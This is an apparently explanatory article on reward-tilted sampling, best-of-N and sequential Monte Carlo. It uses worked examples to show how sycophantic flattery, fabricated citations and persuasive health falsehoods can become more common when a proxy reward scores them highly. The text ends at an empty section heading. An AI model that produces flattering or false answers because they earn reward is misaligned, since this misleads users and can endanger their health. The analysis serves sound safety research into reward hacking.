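# When a base model's harmful outputs also earn high proxy reward

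## What is a reward-tilted sampler, and what does it take from its base model?

A language model can give many answers to the same question, some more likely than others. A reward-tilted sampler is a procedure that draws answers from such a model and shifts the odds towards those that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Developers use it to make answers more helpful or more accurate without changing the language model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants, is meant to produce the same shift by changing the weights.

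An answer can therefore become common because the language model already produced it often or because the reward model scored it well. Both reasons apply to harmful answers as much as to good ones.

### The base model and the reward model

The base model is the language model whose answers the sampler reweights. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability p_0(y|x) to every possible complete answer y. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Some base models have only had pretraining, in which they learn to continue text, while others have also had instruction tuning, in which they learn from examples to respond as an assistant. Large language models tend to reproduce offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty from their training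 data (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*), so the sampler usually starts from a distribution that already gives some probability to harmful answers.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r(x,y). Developers usually train it on comparisons: a person, or another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the scores until they predict those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, write in two equivalent forms:

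P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that judges will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. Only the difference matters: adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward is thus a relative verdict on answers to one prompt, with no fixed level that marks an answer as true or safe.

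The reward is also a stand-in for what people want. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which a computer can calculate, from the true reward, the quality that people actually want and often cannot observe directly. The human judgments behind the proxy are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement figures from three early RLHF projects. In the first, annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time and with the researchers 77% of the time. Annotators in the second agreed with one another 72% of the time, and those in the third agreed with the researchers 63% of the time.

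### The tilted distribution

The reward-tilted distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential function of its reward and then rescales:

p_λ(y|x) = p_0(y|x) exp(λ r(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The tilt strength λ sets how much the reward counts. At λ = 0 the formula returns the base model, and as λ grows without limit all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answers that the base model can produce. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace the form back to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. (Notation varies: their β is λ, while the β of Korbak and colleagues is 1/λ.)

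A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a user writes, "I feel fine, so I've stopped taking my blood-pressure tablets. Good idea?", and the base model can give only four answers.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, λ = 1 | Tilted, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk and suggests calling the doctor | 50% | 2 | 73.1% | 57.1% |
| "Ask a doctor." | 30% | 0 | 5.9% | 0.6% |
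| "Who cares?" | 15% | −1 | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Congratulates the user on trusting their own body | 5% | 3 | 19.9% | 42.2% |

The rude answer almost disappears. The congratulation, which could put the user in hospital, rises from 5% of answers to more than 40%. At λ = 1 the combined share of these two bad answers only rises from 20% to 21%, because the congratulation has replaced the rude answer, and someone who counted only rude replies would report a clear improvement.

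The exponential form is the exact solution to a trade-off between reward and closeness to the base model. Closeness here means the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖p_0) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/p_0(y|x)], which is the average, over answers drawn from a distribution π, of the logarithm of how much likelier π makes each answer than the base model does; it is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The trade-off is to choose π so as to maximise

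J(π) = (expected reward under π) − (1/λ) KL(π‖p_0).

To solve it, take logarithms in the definition of p_λ and rearrange, which gives r = (1/λ)[log p_λ − log p_0 + log Z]. Put this in place of the reward in J. The terms in log p_0 cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = (1/λ) log Z(x) − (1/λ) KL(π‖p_λ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals p_λ, so the tilted distribution is the maximiser. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and adds that the objective is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum. The result also connects sampling with training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that common RLHF algorithms approximate this distribution if they run close to convergence and the model is flexible enough.

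Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. They show that without the KL term, the optimum collapses onto the top-scoring answer or answers, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also separate defining the target distribution from drawing samples from it, and either can go wrong by itself. The congratulation in the table is a fault in the target, because even a flawless sampler at λ = 2 would return it 42% of the time.

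### What the base model passes on

For any two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) drops out of the comparison:

p_λ(y₁|x) / p_λ(y₂|x) = [p_0(y₁|x) / p_0(y₂|x)] × exp(λ[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is one and tilting leaves the base model's odds unchanged at any strength. Suppose a base model gives a wrong date for a treaty three times as often as the right one, and the reward model scores both answers alike. The tilted distribution still favours the wrong date by three to one, however large λ is. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, once KL-penalised training has converged, equally rewarded options also keep the proportions they had at the start.

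An answer with zero base probability stays at zero, whatever the multiplier. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the corresponding result for training: if the starting model gives no probability to any successful answer, neither does any model at a finite KL divergence from it. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that swapping the two distributions in the divergence leaves only a finite penalty on answers that the base model never gives, so such answers could appear.

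Exact zeros are rare in practice because a neural language model gives nearly every token some small chance, so it matters how far a tilt can move a small probability. Wu and colleagues show that when rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a tilt can raise or lower an answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(λ). At λ = 2 that factor is about 7.4, so an answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 draws cannot become more common than about once in 1,350.

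The bound also limits how much a finite tilt can reduce an answer's probability, so a harmful answer with the worst possible score becomes rarer but never disappears. Removing it requires a different rule, such as the filter Korbak and colleagues describe, which gives zero probability to any text containing a curse word and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Fine-tuned models can also inherit from their original model in a looser sense. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) taught small instruction-tuned models to reason about safety and found that their remaining unsafe answers were closer to the original model's distribution than their safe ones were.

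### Best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo

Nobody can sample exactly from the tilted distribution for answers of realistic length, so practical methods approximate it. As Khalaf and colleagues explain, even sampling the next token exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

Best-of-N, the simplest method, draws N complete answers from the base model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest reward. N has roughly the same role as λ, and N = 1 gives back the base model, although Wang and colleagues caution that the method matches the tilted distribution only under certain conditions. Best-of-N depends on the base model because it can return only an answer that the model wrote in those N draws. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 1.6% chance of appearing in a batch of sixteen.

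Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) intervenes while answers are still being generated. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated cycle that extends several partial answers, weights each by how promising it looks, then resamples so that those with high weights are duplicated and those with low weights are dropped. Judging a partial answer is hard because the reward often applies only to a finished one. *Sampling for Quality* estimates how promising a partial answer is by trying several continuations. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) instead trains "twist functions" to predict how well a partial answer is likely to end.

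Zhao and colleagues also tested how well SMC can sample very rare outputs of a base model. They gave a small model pretrained on children's stories the opening "Once upon a time, there was a" and targeted only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Reweighting complete stories from the base model generally turned up none, while SMC with trained twist functions, given enough parallel stories, came close to sampling the target exactly. The experiment targeted toxicity deliberately, and it used a cut-off where a tilt would use a smooth weight. It is therefore evidence of the sampler's power, but not of how often an ordinary reward model would favour toxic text by mistake. Nothing in the algorithm itself favours harmless text, and Zhao and colleagues warn that changing a single sign can turn a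 method for producing harmless text into one for producing harmful text.

### Harmful or harmless, high or low reward

Harm and reward are separate properties of an answer. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) measures them with separate models, one scoring helpfulness and the other harmfulness. It also says that the designers of earlier reward-guided methods aimed to maximise reward without considering safety. The four answers about blood-pressure tablets each show a different combination of high or low reward and harmful or harmless content.

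| | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | Promoted: the careful explanation | Suppressed: "Ask a doctor." |
| **Harmful** | Promoted: the congratulation | Suppressed: "Who cares?" |

Whether a reward is "high" depends on the rewards of the other answers the base model might give to that prompt. An answer gains probability when its multiplier exp(λr) exceeds the average multiplier, Z(x). A class of answers gains probability when its average multiplier exceeds that of the remaining answers.

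Two of the combinations are what a developer hopes for. Suppressing harmless answers is a drawback because it can bury a blunt but correct reply, though the user still gets another answer that may be just as sound. With harmful answers that earn high reward, however, the only part of the formula that could make them less likely makes them more likely instead. The congratulation has the highest score of the four, so no positive λ brings its probability below the original 5%. Drawing more samples or using a better sampler only brings the output closer to the same faulty target.

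Reversing the tilt does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues allow a negative λ for cases where the proxy reward is badly misaligned. In the example, λ = −1 would cut the congratulation to 0.3%, but it would also raise "Who cares?" to 52%. The score lacks the information needed to tell the congratulation from the careful explanation, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as a fact check or a separate harm score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same problem, that maximising user preference alone does not reliably prevent toxic or misleading answers.

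Four kinds of harmful answer could plausibly earn a high score. The first is flattery, a form of sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. For example, a user shares a business plan with the wrong total in its revenue column, and the answer calls the plan brilliant and confirms the total.

A model can confidently fabricate an answer even when the user has expressed no opinion for it to agree with. For example, when a user asks for a court ruling on dog bites, the model might make up a case name, a year and a quotation from the judge, and present them without hedging.

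A persuasive falsehood is an argument for something untrue. One example is an answer that supports the claim that sunscreen causes skin cancer with a moving anecdote, a plausible-sounding mechanism and a reply to the obvious objection. The answer may contain fabrications, but it could cause harm even if it used only real facts, selectively chosen.

Harmful content in an approved style has the surface features that reward models score highly. For example, a user asks how to lose ten kilos in two weeks, and the answer sets out a starvation diet under tidy headings, in a warm tone, with a reminder to drink plenty of water. Every factual statement in the answer could be correct, but following the diet would still harm the user.

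## When does tilting make a harmful behaviour more common?

Whether a class of answers gains or loses probability depends on its average multiplier, exp(λr). Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the size of the change, which applies to any behaviour that someone can recognise in an answer.

An invented example illustrates the formula. A parent asks whether a child needs the measles vaccine. The base model gives three kinds of answer and, for simplicity, answers of the same kind all have the same reward.

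| Kind of answer | Base share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: explains what the vaccine prevents and its side effects | 88% | 0 |
| Overt abuse: insults the parent | 10% | −2 |
| Persuasive falsehood: argues fluently that the vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 2% | +1 |

Without any tilt, 12% of answers are harmful.

### The covariance identity

Let b(y) equal 1 if answer y shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Write E₀ for an average over the base model's answers and E_λ for an average over the tilted distribution. The behaviour's frequency after tilting is then

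E_λ[b] = E₀[b exp(λr)] / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(λr)].

Now subtract the base frequency, E₀[b], after multiplying and dividing it by Z:

E_λ[b] − E₀[b] = (E₀[b exp(λr)] − E₀[b] E₀[exp(λr)]) / Z = Cov₀(b, exp(λr)) / Z.

The change in frequency equals the covariance between the behaviour and the multiplier under the base model, divided by the normalising constant. The covariance is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The identity is exact at every tilt strength. It also holds for a graded behaviour, such as how strongly an answer endorses a false belief, provided the grade stays within fixed limits.

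In the vaccine example at λ = 1, E₀[b exp(λr)] is 0.10 × 0.135 + 0.02 × 2.718 = 0.068, and Z is 0.948. The covariance is 0.068 − 0.12 × 0.948 = −0.046. Dividing by Z shows that the rate of the harmful behaviour falls by 4.8 percentage points, from 12% to 7.2%.

Everything on the right-hand side is an average over base answers, so a developer can estimate the effect of a tilt by scoring and labelling ordinary samples from the base model, without building the tilted sampler. This estimate can be unreliable when a few rare answers carry most of the weight. A batch of 50 base answers has a 36% chance of containing no persuasive falsehoods, and a developer using such a batch would predict that a strong tilt removes nearly all harm.

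### The odds form and the base rate

For a yes/no behaviour the identity takes a simpler form. Let p be the behaviour's base frequency, m₁ the mean of exp(λr) among base answers that show it, and m₀ the mean among those that do not. After tilting, the behaviour has probability p m₁/Z and its absence has probability (1 − p) m₀/Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

odds after tilting = [p/(1 − p)] × (m₁/m₀).

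Tilting makes the behaviour more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. In the vaccine example, m₀ is always 1 because every sound answer has reward 0. The mean multiplier of the harmful answers, m₁, is 0.57 at λ = 1 and 1.25 at λ = 2, so tilting makes harmful answers less common at λ = 1 and more common at λ = 2.

In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for one class of outputs and 0 for everything else. Tilting then multiplies the odds of that class by exp(λ). *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) derives this for a reward that marks correct answers, writing λ as β. The same algebra applies if the reward goes to flattery, so flattery that starts at 2% of answers would reach 53% at λ = 4.

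Shapira and colleagues also write the change in percentage points:

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes/no outcome. It is largest, at 0.25, when the base model shows the behaviour half the time, and zero when the model always or never shows it. Tilting only moves probability between the base model's answers, so it can't change how common the behaviour is if all of those answers show it or none do. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification effectively disappears when a base model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user believes.

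That inference holds for a weak tilt but not for a strong one. For persuasive falsehood, p(1 − p) starts at only 0.0196, but at λ = 4 the two mean multipliers differ by almost 54, and the falsehood's share rises from 2% to 55%. Confidence reliably protects against this only if the base probability is so small that the largest multiplier in use cannot offset it.

### A weak tilt can look safe

Applying the formula to each class gives the following shares.

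| Tilt strength λ | Sound | Overt abuse | Persuasive falsehood | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 92.8% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 0.2% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 0.002% | 55.4% | 55.4% |

At λ = 1, total harm has fallen by 40%, even though the persuasive falsehood has almost tripled. Total harm falls only because abuse was five times as common as the falsehood at the start, and nearly all of the abuse disappears. Once it has gone, the falsehood continues to grow and total harm rises. Total harm is lowest, at 6.8%, when λ is about 0.77, and is back at 12% by λ = 1.77.

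Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the tilting strength beyond which true quality falls while proxy reward still rises. If true quality here means the share of sound answers, the threshold is 0.77. A threshold for one reward model does not carry over to another, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the formula as doubling λ. The same λ can be a weak tilt for one reward model and a strong tilt for another whose scores are more spread out.

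The total harm rate at one strength therefore gives little information about the rate at a higher strength. Counting each kind of harm separately would have revealed the problem at λ = 1, where the falsehood was already becoming more common.

### What "first" means

The table might suggest that tilting selects the persuasive harm first. Whether it does depends on how fast each class grows as λ increases. For a class c whose answers all have reward r_c, the logarithm of its share is

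log p_c(λ) = log p_c(0) + λ r_c − log Z(λ).

The slope of log Z is the average reward at the current tilt strength, a standard result that Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, sets out along with several related ones. Taking the slope of both sides therefore gives

proportional growth rate of class c = r_c − (current average reward).

If rewards vary within the class, its mean reward under the current tilted distribution replaces r_c. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the slope of a behaviour's frequency equals the behaviour's covariance with the reward under the tilted distribution.

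At λ = 0, the average reward in the vaccine example is −0.18. Persuasive falsehood grows at a proportional rate of 1.18 and sound answers at 0.18, while abuse shrinks at 1.82. The starting share does not appear in the rate, so the highest-scoring class has the fastest proportional growth whether it starts at 2% or at two in a million. Biologists call this equation replicator dynamics. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) describes a version in which each type in a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

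"First" is true only in this proportional sense. Measured in percentage points, sound answers gain most at the start, at a rate of 15.8 points per unit of λ against 2.4 for the falsehood, because they are 44 times as common. They also remain the largest class for a long time. A class with a higher reward overtakes a more common one at

λ = log(ratio of base shares) / (difference in reward),

which here is log(44)/1, or about 3.8. A rare harm with a small lead in reward may therefore be the fastest-growing class at every strength a developer tries and still never become common.

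The average reward rises with λ because the tilt moves probability towards higher scores. A class with a fixed reward therefore grows until the average passes its reward, then shrinks. Only the class with the top reward grows at every λ. Sound answers peak at λ = 0.77, when the average passes their reward of zero.

This order also describes the tilted distribution, and training may change a model in a different order. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a mixture of policies whose weights change by gradient ascent on reward. The logit of each weight (its score before normalisation) rises at a rate equal to the policy's current weight times its reward advantage over the average, so a rare policy starts slowly. In the vaccine example, the logit would initially rise at 0.158 for sound answers and 0.024 for persuasive falsehood, so training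 would at first favour sound answers. Natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the distribution, restores the replicator equation and the order found under tilting.

### When an honest answer scores higher

Persuasive falsehood grew fastest in the example because no honest answer had a reward above 0. Suppose instead that 5 of the 88 points of sound answers are excellent honest answers that address the parent's worry directly and clearly, and that the reward model gives these +1.5. Nothing else changes.

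| Tilt strength λ | Ordinary sound | Excellent honest | Overt abuse | Persuasive falsehood | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 41.8% | 50.6% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 91.3% | under 0.001% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 99.3% | under 0.001% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The excellent answers now grow fastest at every strength, so the claim that tilting selects the harmful class first is false here. The falsehood still becomes more common at first, because its reward is above the average. Its share peaks at 7.7% near λ = 2.3, when the average reward passes 1, and then declines towards zero, but it remains more common than in the base model until λ reaches about 5.9. Good top answers therefore guarantee a good outcome in the limit of strong tilting, but not at moderate strengths.

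*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that only the top-scoring answers survive an unlimited tilt, so harmful answers can take over completely only if they alone have the highest reward. If the excellent answers also had a reward of +1, they and the falsehood would keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model, and the falsehood would end with 2/7 of the probability, or about 29%.

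The limit depends on single answers, however, so it can be a poor guide to what happens at the values of λ used in practice. Suppose the base model could also give, once in a million draws, a falsehood with reward +1.6. That answer would eventually dominate as λ grows, but it would become more common than the excellent answers only at λ = 108. For a developer working at λ = 2, the ordinary falsehood with reward +1 is a much bigger concern.

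In the second table, the harm rate changes direction twice. It falls to 6.0% near λ = 0.9, rises to 7.7% and then falls for good. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns for true quality as selection gets stronger: it improves throughout, improves and then declines, declines and then improves, or declines throughout. None of these fits the table, where the honest share rises, falls and rises again. Their theorem that true quality has at most one turning point therefore needs a further condition. For a tilt, it is enough that true quality has no more than one peak or trough as proxy reward increases. Here quality alternates: the lowest-scoring answers are harmful, the next are sound, the next are harmful and the highest-scoring are honest. A developer who saw harm start to rise would be right to reduce λ with the first set of numbers, but could eventually do better by increasing it with the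 second. The developer could not tell the two cases apart early on from the harm rate alone, because it falls and then rises in both.

### Why mean rewards can mislead

The easiest quantity to measure is the reward gap, the mean reward of answers that show a behaviour minus the mean reward of those that do not. For a weak tilt it is also the right one. When λ is small, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, and the covariance identity reduces to

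change in frequency ≈ λ p(1 − p) × (reward gap).

When averaged over many prompts, this approximation gives the most weight to prompts where the behaviour's base frequency is near 50%. One prompt with a base frequency of 50% and a reward gap of +1 outweighs a dozen prompts that each have a base frequency of 2% and a gap of −1. Tilting can therefore make a behaviour more common overall even if the reward model penalises it on most prompts.

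Shapira and colleagues prove that if the average covariance between behaviour and reward is positive, amplification occurs at every strength from zero up to some λ₀. The theorem does not give the size of λ₀, and beyond it the sign of the reward gap can be wrong. In the original three-class example, the mean reward of harmful answers is (0.10 × −2 + 0.02 × 1)/0.12 = −1.5, against 0 for sound ones. Harm does fall at first, as the negative gap implies, but for every λ above 1.77 it is more common than in the base model. This happens because abuse dominates the ordinary mean by being more common, while the mean of exp(λr) gives most weight to the highest scores and so comes to be dominated by the falsehood.

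Spread can have the same effect without any separate class of falsehoods. Suppose that rewards follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution within each group, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ for harmful answers and μ₀ and σ₀ for harmless ones. The mean of exp(λr) for a Gaussian is exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), so the tilt changes the log-odds of harm by

λ(μ₁ − μ₀) + λ²(σ₁² − σ₀²)/2.

The first term is the reward gap times λ. The second depends on the spreads and grows with the square of λ, so it eventually outweighs the first. With a mean gap of −0.5 and standard deviations of 1.5 for harmful answers and 1 for harmless ones, the shift is −0.5λ + 0.625λ², which is negative below λ = 0.8 and positive above it. If 10% of the base model's answers are harmful, that share falls to 9.1% at λ = 0.4, returns to 10% at λ = 0.8 and reaches 33% at λ = 2. Harmful answers score worse on average in the base distribution,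 but a larger fraction of them have very high scores.

A few honest answers with very high reward can also reverse the effect of tilting, making it favour honesty. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. Suppose, for illustration, that every answer endorsing the user's false belief has reward 1, while 95% of corrections have reward 0 and the other 5% have reward 3. The mean reward is 1 for endorsements and 0.15 for corrections, so a weak tilt favours endorsement. If endorsements start at 20% of answers, they rise to 26% at λ = 1. Above λ = 1.36, the high-reward corrections become common enough to push endorsements below 20%, and at λ = 2 endorsements are down to 8%.

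The Gaussian formula illustrates the mechanism, but it is not suited to predicting a crossing point for a real reward model, because real rewards are bounded. A language model with a length limit can give only finitely many answers, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that a distribution over a finite set cannot have an infinite tail. The quadratic growth in the log-odds must therefore stop. At large λ, each additional unit of λ adds to the log-odds only the difference between the highest reward of a harmful answer and the highest reward of a harmless one.

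Measured scores are not exactly Gaussian either. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts from a chat-tuned Llama model. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. *BEACON* (2025) reports approximately normal scores on many prompts, but on others, most answers score highly and a few score far lower. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and also found that the scores need not be Gaussian.

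Low-side tails affect the crossing point because the variance includes deviations in both directions, while a positive tilt gives weight mainly to high scores. If harmful answers have the larger spread only because some of them score very low, the Gaussian formula overstates their amplification. For bounded rewards the formula is still a good approximation at small λ, where skewness adds only a term in λ³. Shapira and colleagues plot score distributions for agreeing and correcting answers to three prompts, and the two kinds of answer are unequally skewed.

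*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) scored 1,024 answers from an instruction-tuned model to each of nine mathematics problems. The rewards formed two clusters, which fit two normal distributions with different means and variances. This pattern appeared with all three reward models in the study. The paper conjectures that training on pairwise choices pushes preferred and rejected answers apart. Two clusters are closer to the vaccine example than to a single Gaussian. If most instances of a harmful behaviour fall in the lower cluster and a few in the upper one, the reward gap will be negative, but a strong tilt will select those few.

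## Is sampling safer than picking the highest-scoring answer?

Developers rarely sample exactly from a tilted distribution. Instead, they run best-of-N or SMC, or search for the highest-scoring answer. These methods return a rare harmful answer with the top reward at different rates. In the vaccine example, the persuasive falsehood makes up 2% of the base model's answers and has the highest reward. Picking the highest-scoring answer returns it every time, while sampling from the tilted distribution at λ = 2 returns it 14.4% of the time. Best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the N draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98^N. That is 7.8% at N = 4, 27.6% at N = 16 and 72.6% at N = 64.

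Sampling is clearly safer than maximisation here, but whether a tilt or best-of-N is safer depends on the harm. The table below adds two variants of the example. In the first, the falsehood scores only 0.01 above sound answers. In the second, it appears only once in 100,000 base answers but has a reward of +10, and the rest of its original probability goes to sound answers.

| Method | Falsehood at 2%, reward +1 | Falsehood at 2%, reward +0.01 | Falsehood at 0.001%, reward +10 |
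|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 14.4% | 2.3% | 99.98% |
| Best-of-4 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.004% |
| Best-of-16 | 27.6% | 27.6% | 0.016% |
| Best-of-64 | 72.6% | 72.6% | 0.064% |
| Maximisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a harmful falsehood scores only slightly higher than the other answers, a tilt barely favours it, while best-of-N favours it as much as it would with a large lead because it uses only the ranking. If the falsehood is very rare but its score is extreme, the tilt is almost as bad as maximisation, while best-of-N hardly ever returns it.

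### Best-of-N responds only to rank

Shapira and colleagues derive an identity for best-of-N that parallels the one for tilting. Let U(y) be the reward quantile of answer y, meaning the probability that a fresh base answer scores no higher than y. For y to win, it must be one of the N draws, and the other N − 1 draws must all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1). Best-of-N therefore multiplies the base probability of y by N U(y)^(N−1). This multiplier averages one over the base model's answers, so subtracting the base frequency of a behaviour b leaves

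E_N[b] − E₀[b] = N Cov₀(b, U^(N−1)).

The identity requires that no two answers have the same score. Many answers in the vaccine example do, but giving each a slightly different score breaks the ties without changing the order of the classes. The falsehoods then occupy the quantiles from 0.98 to 1, and the area under N u^(N−1) over that range is 1 − 0.98^N, as before.

This formula depends only on the order of the rewards. Doubling every score, or compressing them all into the range from 0 to 1, changes a tilt at a given λ but does not change best-of-N.

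The total harm rate still falls and then rises, as it did under tilting. It drops from 12% to 5.0% at N = 2, because an abusive answer is selected only if both draws are abusive, and it rises back above 12% at N = 7.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a measured reward gap predicts the direction of the shift. They used answers from one language model to sort prompts containing a user's false belief by whether the reward model scored agreement above correction on average. They then ran best-of-N with a different, instruction-tuned base model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap. The difference in means predicted the direction in this test, though the identity doesn't guarantee that it will, because it puts most weight on the top ranks.

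### What a small batch protects against

Best-of-N can return a class of answer only if that class appears among the N samples, so it can make any class at most N times as common as in the base model. This limit holds for harms nobody has thought of and for scores of any size. If a harm appears once in 100,000 base answers, best-of-64 returns it at most about once in 1,560. An exponential tilt gives a comparable guarantee only if the rewards are bounded and λ is small relative to their range.

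Even with this guarantee, a service that handled ten million such prompts a day could return the harm 6,400 times a day, compared with 100 times for the base model. The guarantee is also of little use for a harm that the base model produces 2% of the time, since 64 times 2% is more than 100%.

Soft best-of-N combines the two kinds of restraint. As Khalaf and colleagues describe it, the method draws N answers and then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λr), so a harmful answer must both appear among the N and be picked. With N = 16 and λ = 2, it returns the vaccine falsehood about 10.6% of the time, less often than either best-of-16 or the full tilt, but it also earns less proxy reward. Once abusive answers are almost gone, the average reward in this example is almost equal to the falsehood's share, so any method that matched best-of-16 on average reward would return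 the falsehood about as often.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-N whose batch size is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. They calculate that it stays within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the tilted distribution with the same average reward, if rewards are uniformly distributed. A developer can make rewards uniform by replacing each score with its quantile. This would not change best-of-N, but it would change a tilt, which depends on the size of the scores. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates a tilt of the quantiles. With an average batch of 16, it would return the +10 falsehood in the table about 0.016% of the time, whereas the tilt of the raw scores almost always returns it.

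### SMC copies promising openings

The cap of N times the base frequency does not apply to SMC. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the standard algorithm, which weights each partial answer by its current score divided by its score before the latest extension. After resampling, most of the N partial answers can be copies of one high-scoring opening, and each copy is then extended separately and could become harmful.

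Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of the base model's answers open with "Many parents are starting to ask questions", that one in five of these becomes a persuasive falsehood, and that all falsehoods begin this way. Falsehoods still make up 2% of answers, so best-of-4 can return one at most 8% of the time. Now suppose the developer runs SMC with four partial answers, one round of resampling after the opening, and a scorer that strongly favours this opening. At least one of the four has the opening 34.4% of the time. When that happens, copies of it take all four places, and at least one copy becomes a falsehood 59.0% of the time. If the developer then returns the highest-scoring finished answer, it is a falsehood 20.3% of the time overall. With a scorer that strongly disfavoured the opening, SMC would almost never return a falsehood.

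That procedure still ends by picking the highest-scoring answer. Golowich and colleagues note that SMC users commonly do this in mathematics, where any correct answer will do. The basic SMC algorithm instead samples its final answer in proportion to the weights. Using more partial answers brings its output closer to the tilted distribution, so the falsehood's share in the vaccine example approaches 14.4% at λ = 2. Under best-of-N, that share moves towards 100% as N grows.

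Getting close to the target can take many partial answers. Golowich and colleagues bound the sampling error by

H √(C_act (1 + C_χ²) / N),

where H is the number of steps, C_act is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step, and C_χ² measures how far the partial scores are from the ideal ones. The error is the total variation distance, the largest possible gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, including the event that an answer is harmful. With 64 steps, C_act = 2 and perfect partial scores, the bound guarantees an error below ten percentage points only from about 819,000 partial answers upwards. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because this is a worst-case guarantee. Some dependence on length is unavoidable, though. Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC can need a number of partial answers proportional to √H even when the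 partial scores are perfect. They also prove that, with moderately wrong scores, any method that prunes without looking ahead can almost entirely miss outputs that hold at least half of the target's probability, unless the number of partial answers grows with length. The missing outputs could be the harmful ones or the sound ones, so these theorems do not say which way the harm rate would err.

Their experiments measured sampling error and accuracy, not harm. In one, they used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write stories under different prompts, which let them vary the quality of the partial scores while knowing the exact target. With 32 partial answers, SMC's sampling error grew as the scores became less accurate. In another, they tested 500 mathematics problems, and on the large majority SMC's success rate was at least as high as best-of-N's. Less faithful partial scores often gave higher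 accuracy on these problems, perhaps because sharper scores removed wrong attempts sooner. This helps when the score tracks correctness, but by the same reasoning, a sharp score that favoured a persuasive opening would remove honest alternatives sooner.

### Scores for unfinished answers

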